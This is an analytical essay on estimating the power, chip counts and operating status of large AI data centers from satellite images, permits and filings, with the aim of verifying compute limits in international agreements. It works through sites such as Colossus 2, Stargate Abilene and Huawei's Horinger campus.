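Huawei held a ceremony, Envision's subsidiary filed forms, and a business association discussed Colossus 2 in public. For sites like these, the lag mostly reflects when the owner chose or was obliged to disclose something, and whether anyone read it. The lag can even be negative, as it would be for Galaxy if the public could see the January registration. None of these lags measures how quickly an outsider can discover a site that its owner keeps quiet about.

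When analysts are the first to find a site, the lag would depend on their images, their methods and how hard they were looking. The Amazon and Microsoft sites that Epoch came across in New Albany come closest to this case, but Epoch's account gives no dates to calculate a lag from. SemiAnalysis claims that its data revealed Oracle's deals many months before the companies announced them. That would be evidence that it discovered contracts early, but an analyst might learn about contracts without seeing any construction.

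The dates above roughly suggest that images alone would give about two to five months of warning before a site's first building starts operating, if the analyst was already watching the right place. Without documents, an analyst has to wait for equipment that distinguishes a data center from a warehouse. Colossus 2 had its 119 chillers at least 58 days before its first cluster came online. The first AI building at Horinger was structurally complete at least 107 days before it began operating, and Epoch assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. With three to five months between high-resolution images, an unlucky analyst could miss the whole period.

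A state has a better chance of finding a site in time if the agreement restricts only very large sites, because developers build them in stages. SemiAnalysis's article came too late for Galaxy's first 120 MW but almost 14 months before Envision's target date for 800 MW. Huawei is still adding buildings at Horinger three years after the land clearing, and Epoch expects the next large one to open in 2028. A limit of one gigawatt would give a state much more time than a limit of 100 MW, even if its analysts were no better at finding sites.

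An undeclared site would also be hard to pick out in Ulanqab. The city has signed contracts for 89 data center projects, according to 陆. Tom's Hardware cites a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data center projects in the high-tech zone around Galaxy. Alibaba, Apple and Huawei all have data centers within about six kilometers. Any state looking for Chinese AI clusters would already be watching this area and would see new ground work there almost immediately. It would then have to work out which of the many construction sites China had left off its list.

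## Estimating a site's power from cooling, substations and generators

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a building can't store much of it, so the cooling system has to remove heat about as fast as the servers produce it. With even a small shortfall, the rooms would keep getting hotter until the chips slowed down or shut off. Builders therefore install enough cooling for the servers' full load on a very hot day, so analysts can use the cooling equipment outside a building to estimate roughly how much power its servers can draw.

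### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates many sites' power from their cooling equipment. Analysts first identify the type of equipment and count the units. A statistical model then estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Epoch built the model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, with separate versions for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. Two short formulas do the rest:

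IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The *cooling overhead* accounts for the heat that the cooling system also has to remove from power supplies and lighting. Its rough size follows from the peak PUE. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, so each megawatt of IT power comes with 0.2 MW of overhead. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* attributes 60 to 80% of a typical data center's overhead electricity to the cooling system. That leaves 0.04 to 0.08 MW for electrical losses, lighting and offices, which gives a cooling overhead of about 1.04 to 1.08. For other companies, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.4, and the same calculation gives 1.08 to 1.16.

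Counting the units adds little error. The 121 chillers that Epoch counted at Colossus 2 in September 2025 could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. With SemiAnalysis's count of 119, the estimate would have been 197 MW. The capacity of each unit is much less certain. According to manufacturers' specifications, it could be as much as double or as little as half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, although Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice.

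### Google Omaha and its permit

Epoch demonstrates the method on a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The caption to a close-up of one building points out seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and gives the model's result as 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. Epoch compares this with an air permit, which lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute through the towers. The conversion uses a standard unit, the cooling tower ton, which equals 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) per hour, or 4,396 watts:

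- 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 gallons per minute per ton = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 tons × 15,000 BTU per hour = 722.4 million BTU per hour
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures are within 1% of each other. But the permit gives a flow of water, which the industry's rule of 3 gallons per minute per ton converts to heat by assuming that the water cools by about 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If Google's towers cooled it by 15°F, the same flow would carry away 50% more heat.

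The number of towers is a bigger problem. According to NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft permit document from Nebraska's environment department, 144,480 gallons per minute is the total for 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, one per fan, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute. Seven towers would therefore handle 72,240 gallons per minute, which converts to about 106 MW, half the power the caption gives for them.

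Epoch may have run its model on all 14 towers and then captioned an image of only one building, in which case its estimate really does match the permit. If Epoch ran the model on only seven towers, the estimate was double what it should have been, and it agreed with the permit only because Epoch compared it with the total for both buildings.

Epoch's estimate for the site suggests that the caption is wrong and the match is real. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building 79 MW of IT power. A cooling tower ton is 25% larger than an ordinary refrigeration ton because it allows for heat from the chiller's compressor, so about 85 MW of the 106 MW that a building's towers can remove is available for heat from inside the building. Dividing 85 MW by a cooling overhead of 1.07 gives 79 MW. If seven towers could remove 210.5 MW, the same steps would give about 157 MW, twice Epoch's figure. Cleanview's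 *Omaha*, a listing from a company that tracks energy and data center projects, gives 87 MW for a fifth building planned at the site, for which Epoch also expects 79 MW of IT power.

An analyst can easily correct this kind of mix-up in Nebraska, where the state puts its permit files online. But the permit is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC, so an analyst searching for Google would need another source, such as 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*, to connect the permit to Google. In a country that doesn't publish permits, an analyst who counted the wrong number of towers could be off by a factor of two and have nothing to check the result against.

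### Misread and missing cooling equipment

The cooling model's best-known failure was the 1.5 GW estimate for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Epoch's analysts had applied the model for evaporative cooling towers to air-cooled condensers.

Dry units and cooling towers both use fans to blow heat into the outside air, but a tower also evaporates water. Evaporating one kilogram of water removes about as much heat as warming 240 kilograms of air by 10°C, so a tower can remove far more heat than a dry unit with the same fans. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building's IT power at 369 MW, which would be about 440 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The first estimate was therefore three to four times too high, even though the analysts had identified the fans correctly. Epoch lists satellite images, filings and company statements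 among its methods for this site, but not the cooling model.

Written sources would have settled the question. Microsoft (2025) announced that its new facilities in southeast Wisconsin would mostly use cooling that consumes no water, which rules out evaporative towers as the main system. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes the fans as closed-loop dry coolers in two "fins" and says dry cooling covers over 90% of the facility. Lockwood also uses photographs to identify Fairwater as a 450 MW data center that Microsoft was known to be building in Mount Pleasant. That capacity is close to the 440 MW figure above. Without such sources, an analyst could look for the vapor plumes that evaporative towers often give off in cold weather, but would need an image from the right day.

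Epoch caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was absurd for one building. If the same error had turned 100 MW into 350 MW at a large building, the result might have looked reasonable.

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans to count. According to Epoch's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, these buildings cool the servers directly with air. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power, but the exception is significant while a campus as large as New Carlisle uses it.

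### Backup generators and gas turbines

Epoch estimates New Carlisle's power partly from its backup generators. Air permits list the number and size of the generators, and operators often install enough to carry the whole site at peak load. Epoch notes that a May 2026 air permit for 14 more buildings suggests the campus will reach 2.3 GW of facility power. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives about 1.92 GW of IT power, almost exactly what Epoch projects for 2028.

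Estimating power from backup generators only works if Amazon backs up its entire load. Epoch warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. If a company backed up only half its load, the estimate would be half the true figure, and the error would be hard to notice at a building without visible fans.

Permits can also lead analysts to overestimate a site's power. Google's 2023 Omaha permit allowed 176 generators of the two main types, but only 81 were installed when NDEE prepared its 2025 fact sheet. An analyst who relied on the older permit would have estimated more than twice the backup power that existed. In July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment gave notice in *Westwood Solutions LLC* of a proposed permit for 76 more generators of those types and 24 more cooling towers.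 A permit is good evidence of what a company wants to build, but an analyst needs an image to see how much has been built.

The ratings in a permit can also be misread. The Omaha fact sheet gives the energy in the fuel that each engine burns, not the electricity it produces. Together, the 81 installed generators can burn fuel at a rate of about 591 MW. At an efficiency of 40%, which is typical for a large diesel generator, they would produce about 236 MW of electricity. Epoch's estimates imply about 190 MW of facility power for the same two buildings, so the generators could supply roughly a quarter more power than the site needs. An analyst who mistook the fuel figure for electrical output would overestimate the site's power by a factor of about three.

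Unlike backup generators, gas turbines may run all the time. From above, they look larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks, and an analyst who recognizes the model can look up its output. Their combined capacity is a reasonable estimate of the site's power only if they are its sole supply. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, permit documents give the turbines an initial capacity of 360 MW, according to Cleanview. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's IT power at 824 MW, so the rest has to come from the grid.

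The turbines that power a data center can also be off-site. Those for Colossus 2 are just across the state border in Mississippi, so they don't appear in images that show only the data center. xAI also has permits for some turbines that it hasn't installed, according to Cleanview's profile of the company.

The Mississippi turbines became a useful check on estimates of Colossus 2's power once analysts had found them. In June 2026, Epoch calculated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Epoch based its final estimate of 946 MW on a company filing instead. The cooling and generation estimates are 10% and 5% lower than that figure, and they are more persuasive together because a mistake about the cooling fans would not affect the estimate from the turbines.

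### Substations and utility filings

A substation limits how much power a site can draw from the grid. Analysts look for its transformers, which appear as large boxes. A switchyard, which only routes power, can look similar but usually has no visible transformers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even a correct count of transformers gives only a rough limit, because operators often install a spare. Three 100 MW transformers might supply 300 MW, or 200 MW if one is a spare.

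The Federation tried estimating a substation's capacity from an image of the first Colossus data center in Memphis. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one planned substation. The analyst saw another of about the same size and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's plans confirmed this, but the utility reported that the first substation was providing 142 MW and an older one nearby was providing the other 8 MW. The method worked because a similar substation of known capacity was beside the one being estimated. Size alone would be a weaker guide in a country where the equipment is different or indoors.

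Colossus 1 also shows how relying on a substation's supply can lead to an underestimate. The site's planned grid supply was 300 MW, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its IT power at 340 MW, or about 480 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. On-site turbines can supply the difference. The Federation noted that Epoch's estimates of 200 to 500 MW for this site were in line with a published capacity of 300 MW. That capacity was only the utility's share, so the match is weaker evidence for the cooling model than it seems.

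Substations can also be ready long before the servers. In September 2025, the second building at Microsoft's Wisconsin site had a complete substation but was only a foundation, and Epoch doesn't expect it to operate until February 2027. An analyst who added up the substations would have counted power that Microsoft could not use for more than a year. But for a state that wants early warning, an oversized substation beside an empty lot is a useful clue to what the owner intends to build.

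Utility filings give similar information about the future. They can include the load a customer has requested and the date the utility expects to supply it, but customers change their plans. MISO, the grid operator for much of the American Midwest, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. Epoch estimates that the first two buildings together will need only about 880 MW, and not until 2027.

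The MISO figure is also very close to the mistaken 1.5 GW that the cooling model gave for one building. An analyst looking for confirmation could have taken the match as evidence that the estimate was right, but two matching figures support each other only if they describe the same buildings at the same time.

### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

Epoch's most thorough cross-check is at Abilene, where eight large buildings share a design. Epoch compared six sources for the site's power, some that report it directly and others that are Epoch's own calculations from the cooling equipment or the chips. They give between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure.

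The chosen value is near the bottom of the range, so Epoch evidently didn't just average the six. The site's developer, Crusoe, had reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which would mean about 144 MW of facility power at Epoch's usual peak PUE of 1.4. Later evidence also supports the lower end. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six buildings with a total of 618 MW had been delivered, which is also 103 MW per building. Both companies may be quoting the same design figure, so Oracle's statement may not be fully independent evidence.

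The site's two substations, with capacities of 200 MW and 1 GW, are also consistent with the estimate of 147 MW per building, at which eight buildings would need 1,176 MW. At 190 MW each, the buildings would need 1,520 MW, so the site would depend on its turbines at full load.

Epoch's timeline describes the 200 MW substation as enough to power the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW at their peak. Either the turbines supplied some of the power, the 2024 expansion raised the substation's capacity above 200 MW, or the buildings ran well below their peak.

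Epoch calls 139 to 190 MW a relatively narrow range, which is fair for a single building. Across all eight buildings, however, the lowest and highest estimates differ by about 400 MW, or nearly the power of three buildings. An analyst could use these six sources to tell that Abilene was a gigawatt site, but not to show that it was under a limit of, say, 1.3 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* adds that companies don't report the Stargate sites' capacities consistently, so even their direct statements need interpretation.

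### Telling a running site from a finished one

Cooling equipment and generators can be in place months before a building does any computing. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the first building's equipment looked complete from above on 26 September 2025, 202 days before the date Microsoft gave for the start of operations, 16 April 2026. Construction was still under way at the site in September, and the building looked finished by January, so an analyst who waited for the construction crews to leave could still have dated the start about three months too early.

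Epoch's analysts therefore look for smaller signs. At Abilene in September 2025, cars were parked in neat rows beside the first building, while trucks and construction equipment surrounded the second. In March 2026 the third and fourth buildings looked complete but had fewer cars than the first two, which suggested that they weren't fully running. A month later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, about what two buildings would use. Epoch dated the start of operations at the third and fourth buildings to 23 May, allowing another month after Oracle's post.

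Epoch took its date for the second building from the completion date in a Texas state construction filing for the computer halls, and the images are consistent with that date. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has no outdoor fans to watch, so analysts rely on how long the roofs have been finished and whether the generators and roof chimneys look complete.

These dates are less precise than they look. They are based largely on how long earlier buildings took, so a company that now builds faster would finish before the estimated date. Epoch also notes that some companies call a site "operational" when it starts drawing power, and others when its computers are online.

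Thermal images could show more directly whether a site is operating. SatVu's image of the bitcoin mine in Rockdale shows which rooftop chillers and transformers were active. A similar image might have shown whether the Wisconsin building was running in January. SatVu says each high-resolution scene covers 16 square kilometers, enough to compare all parts of a large campus at once.

SatVu did not convert the Rockdale image into megawatts, which would be difficult. The heat leaving a chiller depends on the temperature of the exhaust air and how much air the fans move, but a thermal image mainly shows surface temperature. Wind and weather also change the reading. An evaporative tower can remove a lot of heat while staying fairly cool, because much of the heat leaves in water vapor. An operator can also spread a partial load across every chiller, so a campus whose chillers are all warm isn't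 necessarily at full power. The Federation treats thermal imagery as a subject for future research. For now, it looks more useful for detecting whether a building is on than for measuring its power use.

Drones get much closer, and Epoch sometimes uses their video and thermal images to find out when a site has started running and exactly what kind of cooling it has, which could prevent a mistake like the one in Wisconsin. But someone has to fly the drone near the site. Journalists and local residents may be able to do this in the United States, but a state monitoring a rival from outside the rival's territory could not.

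### Capacity and consumption

All the formulas above estimate capacity, and an ordinary satellite image doesn't show how much of it a site is using. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites reporting by *The Information* that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with its power and cooling equipment. The chillers would have looked the same from above during those outages.

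Even when everything works, a site's average power consumption can be well below its peak. The first two Google buildings in Omaha have 158 MW of IT power between them. At a peak PUE of 1.2, their facility power is about 190 MW. Google's data centers had a lower average PUE of 1.09 in 2025, because cooling takes less electricity on mild days. If the servers draw 70% of their capacity on average, the buildings' average consumption at that PUE would be 158 × 0.7 × 1.09, or about 121 MW. An analyst who estimated 190 MW from the cooling towers and then saw 121 MW on an electricity bill might wrongly conclude that the model had failed.

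Using the wrong kind of PUE causes a similar mistake. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites an average PUE of 1.14 for specialized AI data centers in the United States in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all data centers. Neither average shows how much power a site needs on its hottest day.

Estimated capacity isn't a strict upper limit either. Dry cooling equipment can remove more heat in cold weather, and an operator can bring in more units. Epoch projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.5 GW of IT power in 2027 with only about 1,390 MW of permanent cooling, and allows for mobile coolers to supply the rest. If an agreement capped a site's capacity, an owner could keep the permanent equipment just under the cap and truck in extra coolers later, so inspectors working from images would have to keep checking after construction ended.

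## Working from power to the number and type of accelerators

An analyst who has estimated a site's IT power can work out roughly how many accelerators it holds by dividing that power by the amount each one needs. The answer depends on which accelerator is installed, and satellite images don't show that.

### The chip-count formula

Epoch AI uses this formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

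Chip power is the rated power of the accelerator alone, which manufacturers usually list in their specifications. Multiplying it by the *server overhead* gives the power of whole servers, and multiplying that by the *IT overhead* gives the power of all IT equipment. For Nvidia's GB200 racks, these factors are 1.53 and 1.14. Epoch calculates the server overhead for Nvidia's chips from data sheets, and uses an IT overhead of 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined factor of 1.74, which also comes from the GB200 rack. Applying this factor to a Google or Huawei site means assuming that its servers need proportionally as much extra power as Nvidia's.

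Take 100 MW of IT power and Nvidia's B200 chip, which in GB200 racks has a rated power of 1,200 watts. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put the B200 at about 2.5 H100e. Then:

- 100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14) ≈ 47,800 chips
- 47,800 chips × 2.5 ≈ 119,000 H100e

An estimate can easily be off by a factor of two even when the facts about the building are right. Nvidia's data sheets normally give performance "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. That doubles the figure, but most AI work doesn't benefit from it, so Epoch divides by two. Reported chip counts can also be ambiguous, because a single GB200 "superchip" contains two B200s. A report of 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 or 100,000 accelerators, though in Epoch's experience industry sources usually mean the smaller number.

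Counting Huawei's chips poses a similar problem. SemiAnalysis calculated that 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, would be enough to make 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 1.05 million of the newer 910C. The figures add up only if each 910C contains two dies, so an analyst who mistook dies for chips would count twice as many 910Cs as there are.

### Inferring the type of chip

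Companies sometimes reveal what they have installed, as the developer Crusoe did when it published the number of accelerators at Stargate Abilene. Epoch usually has no such information, so it infers the chip type from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened, allowing about three months between a chip's sale and its first use. It assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft data center that began operating by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own TPUs for a Google site that opened in early 2026.

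The purchase figures are estimates too. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Even if the totals are right, a company doesn't have to spread its chips evenly across its buildings. Microsoft could put its newest chips in one building and older ones in the next, and the two might look the same from above.

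The method works best for a company that mostly uses one type of chip at a time. Huawei designs its own chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that the company shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A Huawei building that opened in 2026 therefore probably contains 910Cs, while one that opened in early 2025 could contain 910Bs or 910Cs.

Knowing that a site is in China is not enough to tell which chips it uses. A copy of Epoch's data published by Globaïa lists about 213,000 Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, at Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei. Some Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips that were smuggled and do not appear in any official sales figures.

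### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Epoch leaves out the North zone because its roofs have so little cooling equipment. In an image from August 2026, one building there had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. Those buildings are unlikely to hold many AI servers. According to Huawei's documents, the campus has "hypernode" servers, which are designed mainly for training and running large models.

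That leaves four finished buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South. Epoch's figures for them fit together as follows:

1. The cooling model gives 286 MW of IT power for the four buildings.
2. Only about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district, the Horinger New Area, are reportedly in use. Multiplying 286 MW by 76% gives about 217 MW, and Epoch lists 216.
3. One building, with 46 MW of that, had not started operating. The other three have 170 MW.
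4. Cottier and Bye estimate that these three hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. That works out to about 1,500 watts per chip, including the overheads.
5. Each 910C is worth about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e. The older chips bring the total to roughly 81,000.

(The 76% in the second step and the 0.76 in the fifth have nothing to do with each other.)

Epoch AI gives running totals after each opening, from which the contribution of each building follows:

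| Building | Start of operation | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, West | 11 June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4, South | 12 May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5, South | 18 August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2, West | 22 December 2026 (projected) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6, South | 17 February 2028 (projected) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

The 76% figure needs the most caution. Because of it, the 170 MW is an estimate of the power that the installed servers can use, not the most that the buildings could supply. With full racks, the same three buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e. The 76% is also an average for a whole district. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that the district has 62 data center projects at various stages and describes complexes belonging to China Mobile and two large banks. Huawei may have filled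 its AI buildings completely or may still be filling the newest one.

Nearly half of the estimated computing capacity is in Building 5. Epoch counts it as running because it looks complete and some of its fans were turning. That is good evidence that the building was removing some heat in August, but it doesn't show that servers filled three quarters of the racks.

The type of chip is least certain in Building 1. Cottier and Bye assume four months between sale and use at Horinger, so Building 1's chips would have been sold around February 2025, when Huawei was moving from the 910B to the 910C. They conclude that it has mostly 910Cs. A longer delay would mean more 910Bs, but Building 1 has less than a quarter of the site's estimated computing capacity, so the total would not change much.

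### Checks on the Horinger estimate

Epoch also compared its power estimate with the capacity of the site's substation, 304 MW, and backup generators, 230 MW, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. If both figures refer to IT power, the cooling estimate of 286 MW is 6% below the substation figure and 24% above the generator figure. If they refer to the equipment's raw capacity, the substation could not run all four buildings with full racks, which would need at least 343 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. It could just about run them with 76% of the racks filled, which would need 259 to 302 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. Either way, a large error in the power estimate looks unlikely, but neither comparison provides information about the chips.

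Huawei's sales provide a rough check on the estimated number of chips. By Epoch's count, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have used about 11% of the stock available for deployment by August. That share is plausible for the company's flagship site, while an estimate several times higher would have been implausible. But a true number of 60,000 would also be plausible, and the check relies on the same sales data that Epoch used to infer the chip types.

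A figure from local officials seems at first to contradict Epoch's estimate. According to El Español, officials put the whole Horinger New Area at 146,000 petaflops of computing for AI, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch estimates that Huawei's three buildings there can perform 1.60 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 160,000 petaflops, which is more than the officials' total for the whole district.

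The officials are probably counting 16-bit operations, which AI chips generally perform at half the speed of 8-bit ones. Huawei would then have about 80,000 of the 146,000 petaflops, or 55%. The official total for all of Inner Mongolia also supports this explanation. It was 363,000 petaflops in August, but Epoch's 8-bit estimates for just two campuses there, Horinger and one belonging to the data center company VNET, total about 404,000. If the officials did mean 8-bit operations, either their totals are incomplete or Epoch's estimates are too high.

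Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for Horinger. If an agreement limited the site to 100,000 H100e, an analyst could not tell from this evidence whether it complied.

### The same power with other chips

The table shows how much computing capacity 170 MW of IT power would support at the rates that Epoch AI's estimates imply for other sites. The Abilene rate uses Epoch's figure of 1,019,000 H100e for that campus.

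| Site that sets the rate | Chips | H100e per MW | H100e in 170 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 1,240 | 210,000 |
| Colossus 2 | Mostly Nvidia | 1,175 | 200,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 790 | 134,000 |
| Horinger, running buildings | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 476 | 81,000 |
| Horinger, Building 6 | Ascend 950DT (planned) | 274 | 47,000 |

If the three Horinger buildings held recent Nvidia chips, they would have about two and a half times their estimated capacity. Xataka cites a similar finding from SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. Epoch's analysis suggests that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Confusing Nvidia and Huawei chips would therefore cause a larger error than the usual error in power, and the two errors could compound. With Nvidia chips and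 1.4 times the estimated IT power, Horinger would have about 280,000 H100e.

A capacity of 200,000 H100e is well outside Cottier and Bye's 90% interval, so they evidently assumed that Horinger uses Huawei's chips. That assumption is reasonable there, because Huawei makes its own chips and US export controls restrict its access to better ones, but it would be less reasonable at a site whose owner buys from several suppliers.

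Even when the supplier is known, the estimate depends on the chip generation. Building 6 can reportedly support 100,000 accelerators and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch assumes the 950DT version, based on the timing, and again assumes that 76% of the space will be in use. The resulting 76,000 chips would add only 37,000 H100e, or about half an H100 each. An analyst who assumed 910Cs, at the same rate as in Buildings 4 and 5, would have projected about 65,000 H100e. Assuming that a newer chip does more per watt would have made the error worse, because the 950DT provides fewer H100e per watt than the 910C.

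H100e is an incomplete measure of computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses it but warns that peak speed leaves out memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software, all of which affect how useful a chip is. In November 2026 Epoch published an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Two sites with the same H100e could therefore serve very different numbers of users. If negotiators set a limit in H100e, builders would have a reason to favor chips with strengths that the limit doesn't count.

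### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

VNET rents data center space to other companies, so an analyst who knows that VNET runs a site still doesn't know whose chips are inside. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, as the chips' owner and user, but marks both as speculative. It estimates that the four running buildings have 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e, assuming they contain 910Cs. VNET has said that the campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training, which is evidence that it is an AI site but doesn't identify the tenant.

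Uncertainty about the owner also makes the chip count uncertain here. Epoch usually infers the chips from the owner's purchases, so the inference loses much of its basis if the tenant isn't ByteDance. Even if it is, ByteDance is an internet company with no particular reason to prefer Huawei's chips if it can get better ones. If the site used Nvidia chips and had as many H100e per megawatt as Colossus 2, its 221 MW would support about 260,000 H100e.

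The evidence that VNET's buildings are running is also weaker. At Horinger, Epoch saw fans turning and, at one building, what looked like water vapor above the cooling towers. At VNET, it assumes each building started running three months after the structure was complete. That is a sensible allowance for installing servers, but a building whose tenant was still waiting for chips would get the same start date.

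VNET appears to have about 50% more computing capacity than Horinger, but most or all of the difference may come from the assumptions. Epoch's entry for VNET mentions no discount for empty racks. It also gives VNET 557 H100e per megawatt, compared with 476 at Horinger, although both sites supposedly run mainly on 910Cs. The 910Bs in Horinger's first building explain only a little of this, and the rest probably reflects different assumptions about how much power each chip needs. With Horinger's occupancy and Horinger's H100e per megawatt, VNET would have:

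221 MW × 0.76 × 476 H100e per MW ≈ 80,000 H100e

That is almost exactly the estimate for Horinger. Cottier and Bye say only that VNET is likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which is more cautious than a comparison of the two headline numbers would be. A state comparing two sites against a limit should apply the same assumptions to both before treating one as larger.

### Who uses the chips and what they are doing

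AI companies often use chips that another company owns. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 in Memphis and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. AI companies commonly rent from cloud companies under secret terms, so Epoch sometimes can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use. It names no user for Horinger, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably has many. Local officials say that more than 80% of the district's computing capacity serves Beijing, about 400 kilometers away, but that doesn't identify the customers there. Envision's Galaxy Campus is for two internet companies that Tom's Hardware doesn't name.

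Satellite images would show all the buildings but not the rental contracts, which would matter if an agreement limited how much computing one developer may use. A developer could stay under the limit at every site but exceed it in total by renting from several data center owners.

Empty racks and idle chips are also hard to tell apart from outside, since neither produces much heat. Images of a building that gives off little heat therefore can't show whether its owner is short of chips or holding them in reserve. Under an agreement that counts chips, the owner would have to declare idle chips, which could be working the next day, but not empty racks.

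An analyst also cannot see whether several buildings are working on the same job. Horinger's running buildings are in two zones, and training one model across both would need fast connections between them. The cables for those connections would be underground or indoors. An analyst might notice crews digging a trench, but nearly every data center campus needs trenches for power, water and ordinary network cables.

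Information about a cluster's purpose usually comes from people. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, wrote that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia. At about half an H100 each, the chips would total roughly 80,000 H100e, about as much as Horinger has now. The sources also said that DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and currently has no plans to train models on them, but it could change those plans without any difference visible in satellite images.

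## Separating built capacity from announced capacity

Published totals for AI data centers often mix sites that are running with sites that are only planned. US developers originally announced nearly 600 projects, with over 30 GW of capacity, to open in 2026, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026). By April, SynMax expected about 200 projects with around 10 GW. A foreign government that relied on the announcements would have overestimated the US capacity opening that year by a factor of about three.

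### Why announcements overstate what will exist

Requests for grid power are the most inflated figures. A developer that wants one data center may apply to several utilities and build wherever it can connect first. If it asks four utilities for 500 MW each, the queues grow by 2 GW, but it will build at most 500 MW.

In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centers, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The highest demand the Texas grid has ever served is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis, where all three work, classifies 311 GW of the requests as "phantom" data centers, which would leave about 46 GW of plausible ones.

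They put the national queue at more than 1,000 GW. SynMax counts about 11 GW of data center capacity added in the United States in 2025, so the queue is about 90 times what developers built that year. In Texas, Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* values the data centers under construction at nearly $90 billion. A 1.4 GW site in Michigan reportedly costs $16 billion. At that price, $90 billion would pay for about 8 GW, or 2% of the Texas queue. It would pay for less if the $90 billion includes chips.

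These comparisons are rough because the federal government publishes monthly data on power plants under construction but nothing similar for data centers, though that may change. Nixon Peabody's *Data center siting strategies* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which the US Energy Information Administration asks 196 companies how much electricity their data centers take from the grid and how much they generate themselves. A mandatory national survey is due to follow.

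Texas now makes applicants pay at least $100,000 for a study and prove that they control the land. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings have slowed since, though the fee is tiny for a project that could cost over $10 billion.

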